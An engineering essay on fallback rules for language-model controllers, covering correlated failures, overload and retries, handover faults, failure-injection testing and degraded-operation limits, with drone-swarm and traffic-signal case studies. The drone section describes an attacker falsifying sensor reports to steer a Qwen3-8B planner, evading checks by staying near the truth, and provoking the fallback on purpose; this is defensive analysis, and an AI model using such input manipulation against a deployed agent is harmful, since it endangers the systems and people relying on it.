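Suppose the model gives no usable answer in 2% of decisions and the rule fails in 1%. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.02% of decisions (0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002). For a controller that makes 96 decisions a day, that is about once every 52 days.

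Now suppose that a common cause, such as an overloaded computer, makes the model and the rule fail together in 0.5% of decisions, and that their other failures are independent. Their individual failure rates are still 2% and 1%, but both now fail in about 0.51% of decisions, or once every two days.

In this example, the rule fails in about 25% of decisions when the model has failed, but in only 0.5% when the model works. A test on an ordinary day would therefore show a failure rate about 50 times lower than the rate when the rule is needed. Giving the rule its own sensor and computer removes some shared causes of failure, which would remain if the rule were improved but kept on the same hardware.

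### Overload and retries

Heavy demand is a common cause of fallback failure that tests on single requests cannot reveal. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 139 groups of papers on programs, many of them language models, that turn requests into network actions. Fifty groups claim that their program is fast enough for its control loop or time budget, but only four support the claim with a matching measurement.

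Li and colleagues tested how demand affects such claims. They built a network of eight routers and used a fixed 0.5-second delay in place of a model's decision. Each route change had to finish within 10 seconds. All 300 requests met the limit when they came one at a time, but none did when about five arrived per second, and the median request then took 233.7 seconds. The requests waited in a real queue, but the times for carrying out the changes came from the earlier isolated runs.

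The explanation lies in the load on the decision-maker:

*ρ* = *λS* / *c*

Here *λ* is the number of requests per second, *S* is the number of seconds each decision takes, and *c* is the number of decisions the system can handle at once. With 4.992 requests per second, 0.5 seconds per decision and one decision at a time, *ρ* is about 2.5. About 2.5 seconds of work arrives every second, so the backlog grows by about 1.5 seconds each second. A request that arrived 160 seconds into the test, the midpoint of the measured period, would have waited about 240 seconds, close to the observed median.

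Requests can also miss their deadlines when the system is below full capacity. In a second test, on a small computing cluster, decisions took 0.1 seconds and the limit was two seconds. Isolated requests met the limit 76.0% of the time, but this fell to 18.6% when decisions occupied about 95% of the available time.

Overload like that in the router test would make almost every model call in a hybrid controller time out, so the fallback would have to take nearly every decision at the busiest moment. A simple rule can probably keep up, since those Li and colleagues tested took less than a millisecond to compute. But if the rule has to wait in the same queue as the model, its action will be late too. The timer and the rule should run outside that queue, and the controller should cancel any call that has timed out.

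Brooker (2022) points out in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that overload often triggers retries, which then make it worse. Suppose calls to a model service normally use half of its capacity. If they all time out and the controller makes three attempts at each decision, demand rises to 150% of capacity, and the timeouts can continue after the original fault has gone.

Brooker (2021) describes a system stuck in this state, completing work at full speed for callers that have stopped waiting. The model provider's log would show calls completing normally, while the controller's log would show only timeouts. An engineer would need both logs to understand the problem.

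### Faults at the handover

Even a sound rule can cause problems when control switches to it or back to the model. If the model has been running a heater at 0.3 and the rule sets it to 1.0, the output more than triples in one step. This probably won't harm a heater, but a similar jump could damage a pump or jolt a car's passengers.

Engineers can limit how fast the command changes. With a limit of 0.1 per minute, the heater takes seven minutes to reach full power, and until then it runs at levels neither the model nor the rule chose. The record therefore has to include both the rule's target and the executed value. Emergency actions need to be exempt from the limit, because a car may have to brake hard at once.

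Rapid switching between the model and the fallback is another risk. Suppose a controller uses its fallback whenever the room is more than one degree too cold and returns to the model as soon as the room is back within that limit. If the model keeps letting the room cool, control passes back and forth every few minutes and the equipment starts and stops each time. Any threshold can cause this, including those that select the mode in Pandey and Küpper's 5G controller. The usual remedies are a stricter condition for returning to the model than for leaving it, or a minimum time in each mode.

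Holding the last action avoids a sudden change, but the action goes out of date. Held data also goes out of date, and in an experiment with drones it was worse than false data.

### A fallback switch for a drone swarm

*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) simulates three drones collecting data from 20 ground sensors. Every five seconds, the language model Qwen3-8B receives a report on each sensor's backlog, battery and radio link, and selects which sensors the drones should visit. A simulated attacker alters the reports so that urgent sensors look unimportant and others look urgent.

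The table shows data packet losses as a multiple of the losses with no attack and no defences. The attacker's control is the share of five-second slots in which the drones followed the attacker's intended schedule exactly.

| Response to the altered reports | Packets lost | Attacker's control | Slots on fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Reject them and reuse the last accepted report | 5.61 | 0.1% | 0% |
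| The same, with a switch to the fallback | 2.24 | 0.2% | 93.3% |

The check rejected every altered report and removed nearly all of the attacker's control, but the drones lost far more packets than they did with no defence. Because the attack continued, no new report replaced the last accepted one, and the model kept planning for outdated conditions. A source log might label all of these decisions "model accepted", so it should also record the age of the data behind each one.

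The switch to the fallback works in four steps:

1. In each slot, the program records a rejection if a report fails a check or the model's schedule neglects some sensors for too long.
2. The program calculates the share of rejections over the last five slots. If it exceeds 60%, which takes four rejections in a full window, a fixed scheduling rule replaces the model.
3. The rule ignores the incoming reports. It gives each sensor a score, the time since its last visit multiplied by its last accepted backlog, and sends the drones to the reachable sensors with the highest scores.
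4. The rule stays in control for at least three slots, and the model returns only after three slots in a row without a rejection.

For example, a sensor that has waited 10 slots and last reported 20 packets scores 200, so it goes before one that has waited 4 slots and last reported 40 packets, which scores 160.

The window keeps a single false alarm from activating the fallback, but it delays the response to a real attack. The minimum time and the clean period prevent rapid switching. In runs without an attack, the fallback controlled 0.3% of slots, or about three in 900, so the switch probably activated it once, for the minimum time.

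Even with the switch, the drones lost 2.24 times as many packets as in normal operation. Homaei and colleagues did not run the fallback for a whole mission on accurate reports, so their results don't show how much of the loss came from the rule itself and how much from its old data. They also replaced rejected reports only with old readings. An estimate calculated from the drones' positions might work better, but they did not test this.

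### When someone provokes the fallback

The drone results suggest why someone might trigger a fallback on purpose. An attacker who can no longer steer the drones can still more than double the losses by causing enough rejections to keep the fallback in control. A fixed rule is also easier to predict than a language model, so someone who knows the rule can plan around it. If outsiders can influence a trigger, the fallback has to be good enough for long periods of use, not only brief interruptions.

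An attacker may also try to avoid triggering the switch to the fallback. The most capable attacker that Homaei and colleagues simulated kept its false reports close enough to the truth to pass most checks, and the fallback controlled only 0.7% of slots. Keeping the reports close to the truth also limited losses to 1.08 times normal.

Source records can help an investigator recognize a provoked fallback. One warning sign is many fallbacks with the same trigger, all traceable to one data source, while independent measurements show normal conditions. Timing may be another, for example if the fallbacks begin whenever a particular delivery arrives.

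The drone system stores the results of individual checks in a hash-chained log, and these results narrow down the cause. If a report fails the integrity check but its values fit the physical predictions, the pattern suggests a transmission fault. If a report carries a valid signature but contradicts the predictions, the problem probably lies in the sensing software that produced it.

A badly calibrated instrument can send correctly signed reports with implausible values, and messages will fail the integrity check whether someone altered them in transit or a transmission fault corrupted them, so neither pattern proves intent.

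### Testing the fallback

Waiting for real failures is a slow way to test a fallback. Suppose a fault in the rule affects 1% of the decisions it makes. Engineers would need about 300 fallback decisions for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. ThermoLLM used its fallback about once every two weeks, so collecting 300 decisions would take more than 11 years. If the rule ran for one scheduled hour a day and made four decisions in that hour, collecting them would take 75 days.

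Scheduled runs also provide some of the fallback-only results that engineers need to measure the model's contribution. Engineers should label these runs separately in the log, since one hour a day would otherwise add about 4 percentage points to the fallback rate. They should schedule some runs on cold nights or at busy times, when common-cause failures are most likely. They can also calculate the fallback rule's action at every step without executing it, which reveals crashes and impossible values but not how the action would affect the equipment.

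*Failure injection*, or causing faults deliberately, tests both the switch to the fallback rule and the rule itself. Engineers can block the connection to the model, delay its answer past the deadline, or replace the answer with malformed text or an out-of-range value. They then check that the equipment stays within its limits and that the record correctly shows what triggered the fallback and whether the decision came from the model or the rule.

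Tests should also combine failures, for example by freezing a sensor during a model outage or blocking the calls from every building at once. Simulating the failure of a single cache would not have predicted Amazon's outage, because the fallback queries were harmful only when many servers sent them together.

### Alarms and a limit for degraded operation

Alarms should count each trigger separately, as Li and colleagues recommend for timeouts and rejections. A steady ten fallbacks a day may look normal, but if the trigger changes from timeouts to out-of-range values, someone may have changed the prompt or the model. Retries also need an alarm. AWS monitors its retry rates because retries can go unused for months and then start in conditions that no team has tested.

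Operators also need a limit above which they declare the system degraded, meaning that it no longer provides the expected service. The formula for overall success, *S* = (1 − *f*)*m* + *fr*, offers a way to set one. If the model's success rate *m* is higher than the fallback's rate *r*, and the lowest acceptable overall rate is *S*ₘᵢₙ, the highest acceptable fallback rate is

*f*ₘₐₓ = (*m* − *S*ₘᵢₙ) / (*m* − *r*)

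If the model succeeds 95% of the time and the fallback 80%, the fallback can make at most 20% of decisions while keeping overall success at the required 92%. Above that share, the operators might warn occupants that the system cannot follow special instructions, or send someone to watch the equipment.

A limit based on overall success can miss the loss of a rare but important function. It also assumes that *m* and *r* stay constant as the fallback rate rises. *SIGMA*'s test of traffic signals illustrates both problems.

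### SIGMA's failure test

In *SIGMA*, the language model reads instructions such as "Ambulance approaching from North and going toward South" and marks which movements through a junction need priority. A separate trained controller chooses the green phase. If the language model fails, the controller continues with no priorities marked. This backup is learned, not a fixed rule, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

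The test made the language model fail at random in a share *p* of simulated episodes, each time for the whole episode. If *J*_full is the average result with the model working and *J*_backup the average without it, the expected result is

(1 − *p*) × *J*_full + *p* × *J*_backup

| Share of episodes with a failure | Average emergency wait (s) | Average wait, all vehicles (s) | Vehicles through per interval |
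|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 77.5 | 9.26 |
| 10% | 28.4 | 76.8 | 9.98 |
| 50% | 47.9 | 76.2 | 10.15 |
| 100% | 72.4 | 74.9 | 10.31 |

Emergency vehicles wait three times as long without the model, while traffic as a whole moves slightly better, presumably because the signals no longer interrupt it for ambulances. An operator who watched only the averages for all traffic would mistake this failure for an improvement.

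The emergency waits match the formula closely. At a 10% failure rate, the formula gives 0.9 × 23.5 + 0.1 × 72.4, or 28.4 seconds. The reported traffic flow is higher than the formula gives, at 9.98 vehicles instead of 9.37 for a 10% failure rate and 10.15 instead of 9.79 for 50%. Flow varies by about 1.1 vehicles between episodes, so chance could easily explain the gap at 10% only if the test covered about a dozen episodes or fewer.

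The formula works when failures strike whole episodes at random, because the episodes with failures are then typical of all episodes. Real failures may cluster in difficult conditions. Suppose one episode in ten has heavy traffic, with the following emergency waits:

| Traffic | Share of episodes | Wait with the model (s) | Wait on the backup (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 20 | 60 |
| Heavy | 10% | 60 | 180 |
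| Average | 100% | 24 | 72 |

If the model fails in 10% of episodes at random, the formula correctly gives an average of 28.8 seconds. If it fails in exactly the heavy-traffic episodes, perhaps because emergency calls overload it, the average is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 180, or 36 seconds. The same failure rate then adds 12 seconds to the average wait instead of 4.8.

The formula can also mislead when the model fails partway through an episode. Suppose the model reads each ambulance instruction only once, when the instruction arrives, and is down for one minute in an hour. Using that share of time as *p* gives an expected wait of 24.3 seconds. But if the instruction arrives during that minute, the ambulance gets no priority, while a much longer outage at another time might not delay it. When the model recovers, it may also start with a traffic jam that built up under the backup.

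Engineers can test for these effects by injecting failures during the busiest hours and in the middle of episodes, then comparing the results with the weighted average. If the results are worse, they should declare the system degraded at a lower fallback rate than they would based on the average.
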